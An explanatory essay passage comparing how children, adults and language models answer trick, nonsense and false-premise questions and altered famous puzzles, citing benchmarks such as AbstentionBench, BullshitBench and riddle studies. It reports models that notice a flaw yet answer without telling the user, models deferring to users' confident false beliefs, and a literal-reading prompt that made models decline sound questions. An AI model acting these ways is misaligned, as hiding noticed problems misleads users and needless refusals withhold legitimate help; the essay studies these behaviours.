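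The contract is a looser explanation than partial matching. Derouet and colleagues (2025) note that the concept changed over the years in Brousseau's own work, which makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it. The contract is also compatible with the gloomier interpretation, because a pupil who trusts that every problem has a solution has little reason to think about the goats. The count of 76 out of 97 is consistent with both, and telling them apart would require changing what the pupils believe the exercise is for.

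### Same question, different purpose

In a famous task, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed young children two equal rows of counters. Once they agreed that the rows had the same number, he rearranged one row and asked again. Many then said that the numbers differed. Piaget concluded that they had not yet grasped conservation, the principle that rearranging things does not change how many there are.

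In 1974, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson kept the counters and the question but made the rearrangement look like an accident. JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, has a demonstration of their method from two laboratories at the University of Louisville, using four counters of each colour and children aged four to six. In one condition, the researcher pushes the counters in one row closer together. In the other, a teddy bear that the researcher has introduced as "very naughty" does it. JoVE reports that 12 per cent of the children answered correctly when the researcher moved the counters, and 62 per cent when the bear did.

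The suggested explanation is that the children understood the question differently. An adult who deliberately changes something and then asks about it seems to be asking about the change, so a child may answer about the length of the row. When a bear has spoiled the game, the adult has an ordinary reason to check whether the numbers are still equal.

A child choosing at random between "the same" and "different" would be right half the time. The score of 12 per cent is far below that, so something was steering the children towards the wrong answer. But the 62 per cent score with the bear is not far above chance, and more than a third of the children still failed. The change of purpose removed much of the error but did not show that every child had the concept.

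The bear may also have helped children answer correctly without understanding number. *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)*, from the revision site Save My Exams, attributes to Moore (1986) the objection that the bear distracted the children, so they never noticed that anything had moved. They would then have said "the same" only to repeat their earlier answer. Having the bear take a counter away would test this. Children who understand number should change their answer, while distracted children would still say "the same".

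Rose and Blank, also in 1974, left out the bear and asked the question only once, after the change. According to a teaching summary by ShortCutsTV (2017), six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly when asked once than when asked twice. In everyday conversation, an adult who repeats a question usually wants a different answer. ShortCutsTV compares this to being asked twice, more loudly the second time, whether you ate the last biscuit.

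The experiment closest to the dispute over trick questions changed only what the asker seemed to know. In *Indicating when you do not know the answer* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2004), 149 children aged five to nine watched a staged event and were later questioned about it by an interviewer who had either watched with them or been absent. Some of the questions had answers the children could not have known, and the children were more likely to say "don't know" to these when the interviewer had been absent. A question from an adult who saw the event sounds like a teacher's test, which normally has answers, whereas an adult who missed it needs information and would be misled by a guess.

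The purpose children saw in the questions only partly explained their guesses. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, interviewed six- and eight-year-olds about an event in their classroom. Instructions given before the interview led the younger children to say "don't know" more often when that was right, without reducing their correct answers to other questions, which points to a misunderstanding about what the adult wanted. But letting children first describe the event in their own words also helped with unanswerable yes/no questions, and it helped the younger ones answer more of the answerable questions correctly. Waterman and Blades take this as evidence that memory and thinking also contribute.

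Together, these experiments offer a way to test the defenders' claim about language models. A tester can keep the problem the same and change the apparent reason for asking it, for example by calling it a brainteaser. The tester also needs questions whose usual answer is right, as with the missing counter, because a system that has merely switched to a new habit will get those wrong.

### Where the comparison with models fails

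The human results undermine the inference that a model lacks a concept because it gave a silly answer, but they don't show that the model has the concept. Speckmann and Unkelbach could check whether participants knew who took the animals onto the ark and count only those who did. With a model, whether it has the relevant knowledge is the point in dispute.

Changing the apparent purpose of a question is also harder with a model. Waterman and colleagues changed it without altering any questions, by having the interviewer miss the event. A model usually has only the text it is given, so the tester must write the new purpose into the prompt, and the added words may improve its answers for other reasons.

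Children and models may also answer too readily for different reasons. A child is answering an adult who has authority over her and remembers what she said a minute ago. A model in a fresh chat has no such history with the user. It may have learned the habit of answering from its training text, or from post-training in which people preferred replies that gave an answer. Developers could change that habit by training the model differently, whatever explains the children's behaviour.

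Early tests of models on questions like the one about Moses gave mixed results. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), one version of GPT-3 fell for 72 per cent of them, including a question about who designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid" (it is in Barcelona). *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave an early ChatGPT trivia questions from a human study, such as one that calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, and told it to say "wrong" if it found an error. ChatGPT never reported an error in the correct versions, and it reported some when a closely related wrong word had replaced the right one. These systems are long out of date, and similar error rates in models and people would not show that the errors had a similar cause. The evidence for partial matching in people comes partly from reading and response times, which have no simple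 equivalent in a model.

Many people accept the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to say what it means. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four language models on three illusions of this kind by measuring the probability each model assigned to the sentences. None of the four consistently showed the human pattern, but they did not process the sentences accurately either.

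## Questions with nonsensical or false premises

Someone who asks "Does Theo's wife hate sonnets?" assumes that Theo has a wife. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. The speaker never states it, and a listener who answers "yes" or "no" accepts it, so a false one is easy to leave unchallenged. To challenge it, the listener has to reply that Theo isn't married instead of answering the question.

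In ordinary conversation, listeners seldom need to challenge a question's premise. Asked about Theo's wife, a listener who had never heard of her would add her to what he knew about Theo and answer as best he could. The philosopher David Lewis called this adjustment accommodation in a 1979 paper. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), the source of the Theo example, describes it as the listener updating the context to fit what the sentence presupposes. People even accommodate more than they have to. For "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", formal theories of meaning predict only the presupposition that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, but people typically conclude that he is married.

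Lewis thought that accommodation has limits. Theo having a wife contradicts nothing the listener believes, but France having a king does, so the listener should object. A model that names a king anyway may not know that France is a republic. It may know this but not have checked the question against it, as people seem to do with the question about Moses and the ark. Or it may have noticed the mistake and gone along with it, as a polite listener might. A tester can tell these apart only by leaving the model free to object, which the first people to try nonsense questions on language models mostly didn't do.

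### The dispute over GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, before developers routinely turned language models into assistants, and it only continued text. The software engineer Kevin Lacker wanted to see how close it came to passing a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, he describes giving it a document that began with five trivia questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, and their answers. He then added his own questions and let GPT-3 continue the document.

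When Lacker asked how many eyes various things have, GPT-3 correctly answered two for a giraffe and eight for a spider, but it also answered two for a foot and one for the sun. Asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I, which Lacker considered a good guess in a sense. He concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but was not quite able to call a question nonsense, and he advised judges in Turing tests to ask some nonsense questions. GPT-3 also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. That question had no false premise, and no charitable reading of it makes the answer right.

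That August, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis put together 157 tests of GPT-3's common sense. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports that he ran all but nine at two settings, one that always took the most probable continuation and one that allowed some randomness. Using both settings made it harder to blame a failure on an unlucky random choice. In MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) conceded that the sample was small but reported major problems "in every domain of reasoning and comprehension that we tested".

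Many of these tests were openings of short stories. In the best known, a thirsty person accidentally pours some grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell whether it is all right because of a bad cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the drinker died. This is absurd as practical reasoning, since grape juice is harmless, but less absurd as fiction. GPT-3 was trained to predict how texts continue, and an author who mentions a stray ingredient and then a drinker who can't smell is often setting up a poisoning.

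The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought the complaint to a wider public in The Economist in June 2022. He and David Bender had asked GPT-3 several nonsensical questions. One was when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 answered with a date. Hofstadter thought the answers showed that GPT-3 was unaware even of its own ignorance.

### A prompt that permits "nonsense" as an answer

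Defenders replied that GPT-3 was continuing a document rather than answering a person. Every earlier question in the document had received a serious factual answer, so the most likely continuation was another such answer, even to an odd question. Lacker himself had pointed out that his prompt contained no nonsense questions, and he linked to a prompt by Nick Cammarata that handled them.

A user of the forum LessWrong called rictic later recommended a simple remedy, which the programmer Simon Willison shared in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The prompt instructed GPT-3 to answer questions about things that had actually happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. According to rictic, GPT-3 could then often distinguish the two. The prompt contains no facts about Egypt or bridges, so if it was enough to make GPT-3 reject the nonsense, GPT-3 must already have had what it needed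 to recognise it, and the silly answers had come from the kind of document it was continuing.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not the unusual ones made sense. To test this, he wrote a new prompt that allowed three replies: the answer, "I don't know", and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He gave an example of each, then asked more than two dozen questions, many of them odd but meaningful.

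GPT-3 rejected a question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it also replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which has a plain answer (there are nine muses and eight planets). It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's licence. When it gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but far from reliably, and he cautioned that the sample was very small.

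Davis's result weakens the defence of GPT-3 but does not re-establish Hofstadter's original criticism. GPT-3 could clearly produce something other than a made-up date, so Hofstadter's examples did not show the limit of its abilities. However, some of its apparent skill at spotting nonsense came from treating sound questions as nonsense too. The psychology students who studied "NOAH" in capital letters likewise became more inclined to call any question distorted.

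### What would count as evidence of absence

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) had by then turned the defenders' reply into a general rule: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means drawing answers from a model. Gwern reported that a different prompt or setting eventually worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail. The rule also follows from GPT-3's training on both foolish and sensible text, because a foolish answer may faithfully imitate the kind of text the prompt resembles.

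Taken strictly, the rule is hard to fault, because there is always another prompt to try, but for the same reason sceptics could never satisfy it. It is more useful to ask how much evidence a run of failures provides. Suppose a model able to recognise nonsense would do so under 30 per cent of reasonable prompts. It would then fail under ten independently chosen prompts with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so ten failures in a row would be strong evidence that the ability is missing. If it would succeed under only 10 per cent of prompts, ten failures in a row would happen 35 per cent of the time and would be weak evidence, but fifty would happen only about once in 200 tries.

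The calculation assumes that the prompts differ in whatever might be causing the failure. Fifty trivia quizzes without a single nonsense question provide about as much evidence as one prompt, not fifty. A sceptic should therefore include prompts that tell the model that some questions are nonsense and how to respond to them. Running the same prompts on another system known to have the ability would also help. If that system passes and the first one keeps failing, the prompts are probably not the cause.

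The other half of Gwern's rule, that sampling can show knowledge is present, holds only when the tester has ruled out ways of reaching the same answer without that knowledge. If a model guesses whether each of ten questions is sense or nonsense, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so someone who tries 1,000 prompts can expect about one to succeed by luck. A tester who chooses that prompt by recognising the right answers has supplied the knowledge. Davis's test shows how a correct "yo be real" can also come from a reaction to unusual wording.

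*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* quotes a further argument by Gwern about trick questions. Gwern thought it "logically impeccable" that a model trained on enough text would come to understand it, because guessing could not get a model through "all possible trick questions". The post explains that enthusiasts for larger models know a guarantee of eventual understanding is not enough, and that they also need some idea of when a real model might get close. They base this on GPT-3 having been meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and they expect the next feasible increase in size to bring another such gain. The post's author does not share that expectation. The argument is also of limited use to a tester, because nobody can ask all possible trick questions.

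### What changed with chat assistants

The reply that GPT-3 was only continuing a document doesn't apply in the same form to chat assistants, because "that question makes no sense" is a normal response from an assistant. A weaker version still applies, since a model may learn to answer questions without learning to check them if nearly all the exchanges in its training contain a question worth answering.

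Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RuozhiBench*, tested language models on questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum whose name means roughly "moron forum" and whose members compete to post absurdities that sound plausible. One poster asks why his laptop's fan is still so loud after he pressed the mute button. The researchers selected 677 questions from 86,000 posts and translated them into English. Seventeen models answered in their own words, so they could object to a question's premise. Three other models then rated the answers from 0 to 4, using a written explanation of each trick.

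The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, averaged 62 on a scale of 100, and GPT-4o averaged 54. Zhai and colleagues also rewrote 342 of the questions to remove the trap with as few changes as possible, and the three models they compared scored clearly higher on these normal versions than on the originals. The topic and wording hardly changed, so the trap caused much of the trouble. A few of the questions are less clear as tests of false premises. For example, it is silly to ask whether a moving car will overturn if you stick out a leg to trip it, but a model can answer "no" without rejecting a premise.

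The ratings are also unreliable. Even after repeated ratings were averaged, two of the judging models differed by at least two points out of four on about half of the answers. Partly for this reason, Zhai and colleagues made a second version, in which a model sees two ready-made answers and picks the better one. Llama 3.1 70B led with 78 per cent, and Claude 3 Haiku dropped to the middle of the ranking with 70; guessing would give 50. In this version a model can only choose an objection that another model has written, which is much easier than thinking of one.

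*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. False premises are one of six kinds, which also include missing information and questions nobody can answer yet. The models could again reply freely, and the scoring was lenient, counting "I don't know", a caveat or a remark about what was wrong with the question as holding back. The twenty models, mostly from 2024, still answered outright in a large share of cases. Size made little difference; the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did about as well on average as the 8-billion-parameter version.

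The same paper has some evidence on where the habit of answering comes from. The developers of the Tülu 3 family of models published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test every stage. Training on example replies, and then on judgements of which reply is better, made the model decline to answer more often on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded it for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, made it decline less often. At least for this family, these results fit poorly with the popular idea that models go along with nonsense because training on people's preferences has taught them to please.

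Training for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less on average. That figure covers every kind of unanswerable question, so the drop for false premises alone may be larger or smaller. When the researchers removed the background from mathematics problems, leaving only the final question, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and calculated an answer, whereas the pupils who worked out a ship captain's age from his sheep and goats used numbers they had been given.

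The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap in reasoning models, which internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to say when a problem was unsolvable. In such cases the model did not overlook the flaw, so partial matching, as in the Moses illusion, does not explain the error.

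Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that described when a model should hold back from answering. It worked for both ordinary and reasoning models without making them reject many sound questions, a better result than Davis got from GPT-3 with a similar instruction. They doubt that the prompt repairs the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but the result does show that these models were able to hold back more often than they did by default.

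### Does a model have to refuse?

The nonsense in Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is the hardest to spot because it looks like professional jargon. The current version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, each built from real terms that don't fit together. According to Arena, a site that ranks AI models, three judging models sort every reply into one of three classes. A reply counts as "clear pushback" if the model rejected the question as incoherent, "partial" if it raised some problem but still worked with the premise, and "accepted nonsense" if it answered as if nothing were wrong.

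In Arena's results from spring 2026, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 37. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, the top rates rose quickly in late 2025, and before then any model was likely to accept nonsense at least half the time. The 91 per cent result is evidence against the view that falling for nonsense questions is a fixed limit of language models.

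The lower scores are harder to interpret. In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5. His documentation, kept up to date in *BullshitBench v2* (petergpt), gives the model's full breakdown: 34 replies with clear pushback, 39 with partial pushback and 27 that accepted the nonsense. The model caught about a third of the questions by the headline measure, but nearly three-quarters if partial objections count as noticing.

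Some replies in the lowest class also contain an objection. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an analysis on a personal website, quotes the scoring instructions, which give zero to a model that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. One question concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of paragraphs in a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this is not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring scheme on it, and all three judges gave it zero. A phrase search in the critique found explicit signs that the model had noticed the nonsense in 194 of 3,242 zero-scored replies, or 6 per cent. Moving those replies up a class would hardly change the averages for Anthropic or OpenAI, so the way they were scored does not explain Claude's lead.

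Gemini's reply is an almost pure case of accommodation. Gemini detected the problem, gave the phrase a meaning that made the question answerable, and answered without telling the user. A consultant might do the same for a client who had coined the phrase. But a user who had picked it up from a bad website would come away believing that lawyers measure fiduciary intensity. Even by the critique's account, an objection that never reaches the user is worth no more for safety than a failure to notice the problem.

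BullshitBench therefore leaves models free to reject a question, and they must do so to score well. It has no strange but sensible questions like those Davis asked. All 100 items are nonsense, so a model that dismissed every question would get a perfect score. Nothing suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 does this, but its score of 91 per cent doesn't measure how well it distinguishes nonsense from unfamiliar questions that make sense.

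The scoring also complicates Arena's finding that extra reasoning often made models worse at this task. Arena suggests that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever problem they get, which agrees with the results from Tülu. The critique found that longer replies also contributed. Judges had to consider whether the answer outweighed the objection, and scores tended to fall where reasoning made replies longer. Claude's replies became shorter with reasoning, and its scores rose slightly.

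### Ignorance, inattention or deference

Real users rarely ask nonsensical questions, such as ones about the sun's eyes, but they do ask questions based on false beliefs. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote such questions about health, science and general knowledge for *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. Reasoning models were 2 to 11 per cent more accurate than models without reasoning, but they still failed to challenge between 26 and 42 per cent of the false presuppositions. This small gain contrasts with the losses in AbstentionBench, but the two studies made different comparisons. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each reasoning model with the model it was made from, and many of their questions lacked necessary information rather than assuming something false.

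Sathyanathan and colleagues also varied how strongly each question expressed its false assumption, and found that the models' responses depended on it. Ignorance doesn't predict this, because a model that lacks a medical fact lacks it however confidently the user states the myth. Models would be sensitive to the asker's tone if they deferred to users, as people do when they accommodate a confident speaker. The Stack similarly describes GPT and Gemini as "assuming that humans know best". But forceful wording could also affect responses without any deference, by acting as a cue that draws the model towards text in which the myth is true.

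One way to separate these is to ask the model to judge an answer instead of giving one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) uses two sets of German questions with false presuppositions about politically sensitive subjects. In the original studies, models received the questions without special instructions and were free to object, but they frequently accepted the false presuppositions. The new study shows a model the question and a reply, and asks whether the reply rejects the false presupposition. A model that judges well but answers badly must have the concept of rejecting a premise.

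However, the judging model also sees the false presupposition spelled out, and finding it is most of the difficulty. Someone who has just read "Moses had no ark" can easily mark other people's answers to the Moses question. Good judging would therefore rule out the most basic failures of understanding, but it would not show whether the answering model had noticed the false presupposition. It would be more informative to ask the model separately whether the assumption is true, without mentioning that anyone had assumed it.

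### Negotiating a poorly posed question

People often try to work out with the asker what a flawed question should have been, rather than simply answering or rejecting it. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied this on r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum where people ask whatever they like. They define a question as poorly posed if answerers who think about what the asker wants still can't identify one dominant interpretation. In one exchange, a user asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors. The first answer dealt with their schooling and title, and the asker then explained that he had wanted to know whether they can prescribe medicines.

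The researchers took 500 such exchanges and had two models list possible interpretations of each question. They then checked which interpretations every answer in the thread addressed, giving more weight to answers with more votes. Entropy measures how far the answers spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of support for interpretation i. H is zero when everyone answers the same interpretation and 2 when support divides equally among four. High entropy marks a poorly posed question. Askers who replied on such threads were more likely to say they had got what they needed. Some had only a vague idea of what they wanted to know, and an answerer's unexpected interpretation helped them find it.

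Twelve models answered the same questions in at most five sentences. On average, a single human answer addressed 44 per cent of the listed interpretations, and a single model answer addressed 77 per cent. The people tended to pick an interpretation and negotiate, whereas the models tried to cover everything. The method may explain part of the gap, because models wrote the list of interpretations and Reddit comments can be very short. However, the list included 78 per cent of the interpretations that a group of students proposed for a sample of the questions.

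The differences between models and people were more telling when the people agreed with each other. Asked "Why can't I get drunk?", people mostly understood the writer to be drinking without feeling the effect. Models wrote about the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol. On questions like this, models tended to settle on a different interpretation from the people or remain spread over several. This counts against the claim that a model's odd answer to a trick question is what a cooperative listener would say, because a cooperative listener starts by considering why someone would ask. The models were from 2024 and had a single turn each, so they could cover several interpretations or ask what the writer meant, but they couldn't get a reply.

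## Familiar puzzles with a changed or added detail

When a question closely resembles a famous one, the listener has an extra clue to what the asker wants, because the famous question has a known answer. Testers exploit this by changing the detail that made a well-known riddle hard and checking whether the model still gives the old answer.

The best-known example is a riddle about a surgeon. In the version used in *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a traffic accident kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon who sees the boy cries out, "it is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they picture a man. A user of Le Chat, the French company Mistral's assistant, changed the riddle so that there was no puzzle. In the changed version, an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he can't operate because the boy is his son. Asked how this was possible,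 Le Chat replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother and that the riddle highlights gender bias.

In another popular puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. International Policy Digest's *The ‘Artificial Stubbornness’ of ChatGPT when Solving a Simple Puzzle* traces it to Alcuin of York, who died in 804. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) gives the farmer a boat with "three separate and secure compartments", so he can take everything across in one trip. A model that has him take the goat first and come back for the others is giving the solution to the original puzzle.

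*ICL Optimized Fragility* also contains an altered Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows hides no prize, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever the first choice was wrong. In the altered version, the host opens no door and asks whether the contestant would rather have door 2. If he would have made that offer regardless of where the prize was, each door still has a one in three chance of hiding it, and switching doesn't help.

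cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, collected many such questions on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling a lever would send it towards someone alive. cpldcpu expects models to solve the problems as stated, so a model that weighs one life against five has failed.

### Scores on original and altered versions

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons instead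 of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon.

For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 people collect simple puzzles in Chinese and change a condition in each, which produced 158 pairs of text problems. In one original, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart, and the solver works out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. The two Chinese texts differ by a single character.

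In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Nine models answered every riddle and its altered version ten times with their reasoning modes off, and 100 adults answered six items each.

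| Study | Who answered | Originals correct (%) | Altered versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| | o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| | o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
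| | Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| | People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 86 per cent shows that language models can solve altered riddles, even without a reasoning mode. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Gemini on the original riddles but far worse on the altered ones, so a high score on famous riddles is a poor predictor of how a model will handle altered versions.

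The people's scores are weaker evidence of human flexibility than they seem, because the comparison favours them. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard of a horse called Sunday has no remembered answer to give by mistake, whereas the models had probably read most of these riddles many times. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well, some of whom would surely start to say "the horse" before they noticed the Monday.

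Altered puzzles can also have several valid answers, and models look worse than they are if only one is counted as correct. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and reworded any variant to which a model gave an unintended but valid answer. The leading models still scored nearly perfectly on the originals and much worse on the variants. Fascendini and colleagues instead allowed for other valid answers in their scoring. They accepted a horse called Sunday as an answer to even the altered cowboy puzzle, since the cowboy could ride a horse of that name out of town on a Monday.

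Models also repeat familiar answers outside riddles. Researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York gave models medical ethics cases in which the usual dilemma no longer arose, and the models often gave the standard response anyway.

### Recall or a corrected typing error

The obvious explanation is that the original puzzle and its solution appear so often in the model's training data that a near-copy triggers the same solution, and the changed detail has too little influence on the answer. Similarly, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two" because "Moses" is close enough to "Noah".

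Defenders can reply that the model corrected what looked like a typing error. People misremember riddles and leave words out, and an assistant that took every slip literally would be tiresome. Someone who writes that two cars leave two cities in opposite directions, and asks when they will meet, may well have chosen the wrong word. This is the objection from user intent again, except that here the model can identify the question the user probably meant.

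Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is rational because questions that look like riddles nearly always contain one. They answer that the models would still have failed to check whether the content called for a trick. This is a good answer for a model that reacted to the general look of a riddle, but not for one that noticed "Monday" and judged it a mistake, because that model did examine the content.

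Two findings are compatible with both explanations, though they seem to establish recall. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The more accurately a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Malek and colleagues had models rewrite 64 of the simplified puzzles in new settings, so that the chameleons became football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the rewritten versions than on the ones that resembled the originals; GPT-4o's score rose from 33 to 52 per cent. Resemblance to a famous puzzle clearly causes much of the difficulty, and the models can often handle the simple logic. But a model must have learned the original either to recite its answer or to treat the change as a typing error.

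How reasonable it is to suspect an error depends on the edit. For illustration, take all the messages that differ from a famous puzzle in some detail, and suppose that the writer made the change on purpose in 2 per cent of them. Suppose also that a particular edit has a probability of 0.5 when the writer is changing the puzzle deliberately and 0.01 when he is making a slip. Then, by Bayes' rule:

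P(deliberate, given this edit) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

Slips outnumber deliberate changes by 49 to 1, but a deliberate change is 50 times as likely as a slip to produce this edit, so the edit is about equally likely to be either. The odds are very different for other edits.

| Edit | Share of changes made on purpose | Probability if deliberate | Probability if accidental | Chance that it was deliberate |
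|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| A dropped word that people often leave out | 2% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One changed digit | 2% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| An added clause saying that the surgeon is male and the boy's father | 2% | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | above 0.99 |
| Starting edit, but more of the writers are testers | 20% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

A long added clause is thousands of times more likely to come from someone who wants to change the riddle than to appear by accident. Any exact wording is improbable even when the change is deliberate, because there are so many ways to write the clause, but only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. The typing-error defence is quite strong, however, when the only change is a single missing word, as in the bat-and-ball problem without "more".

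The share of deliberate changes is the least certain number in the calculation. Someone who pastes a riddle from a website makes no slips, and someone who already knows the answer has little reason to ask an assistant for it, so testers may well send more than 2 per cent of the near-copies. At 51 per cent, silently answering the original is also a poor choice, because the assistant can solve the puzzle as written and add the usual answer in case the user meant the original. Fascendini and colleagues ruled that out by asking for "one definitive answer".

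### Telling the two apart

If models go wrong because they suspect typing errors, assuring them that there are none should prevent most of the mistakes. Yan and colleagues tried this with a prompt that guaranteed the problems were correct and told the model to follow their literal meaning. With the prompt, models scored an average of 47 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, compared with 52 points lower without it. OpenAI's o1 improved more than most, from 30 to 41 per cent on the altered problems, but remained far below its 86 per cent on the originals.

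Even that modest gain may overstate the role of correction, since an instruction to read literally can also make a model read more carefully. It may also understate that role, since a model might not treat the guarantee as true. The prompt also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82 to 44 per cent. Yan and colleagues found in the replies that models had often become too strict about wording. For instance, models asked whether a game was fair would question the definition of "fairness" and decline to answer.

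Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, ran a similar test on competition mathematics problems with an unusual condition added. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 30 per cent of them, compared with 73 per cent of the original problems. When the researchers inserted a note into its response saying that the problem contained no typing errors, it solved 36 to 43 per cent, depending on the note's wording. Most of the gap remained, and the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 34 altered problems.

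Another approach is to make an edit that is clearly deliberate. Nobody types "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" by accident, so Le Chat's answer is hard to excuse as correcting a user's mistake. Some even odder replies to the same question accept that the surgeon is a man but explain that the boy has two fathers, one of whom died in the crash, although the question mentions no crash. These replies reflect the edit but still fill in the rest of the scene from the original puzzle.

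In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) rewrote the Monty Hall problem too extensively for the changes to be mistaken for an error. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. He picks a door. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep behind it, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one.

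- If he had picked the ordinary sheep, the host would have had to reveal the valuable one, so he didn't pick that.
- If he picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one.
- If he picked the car, the host had two sheep to choose from and would have revealed the ordinary one half the time.

The valuable sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind his door. He should keep that door, which gives him a two-in-three chance of winning, yet several models answered "switch". They most likely recalled the answer to the familiar puzzle, though this one is hard enough that some may have reasoned badly. Avena and colleagues also disguised other famous paradoxes without changing their answers, and average performance fell by more than 20 per cent. The disguised paradoxes contained no apparent error for the models to correct, so correction can't explain that drop.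 The drop suggests that some of the models' success on the famous versions came from recognising them.

A tester can also ask the model to restate the question before answering. Some assistants' instructions now require this for classic puzzles. If the restatement contains the original detail instead of the new one, the model missed the change while reading; if it is accurate but the answer is still the old one, the error came later.

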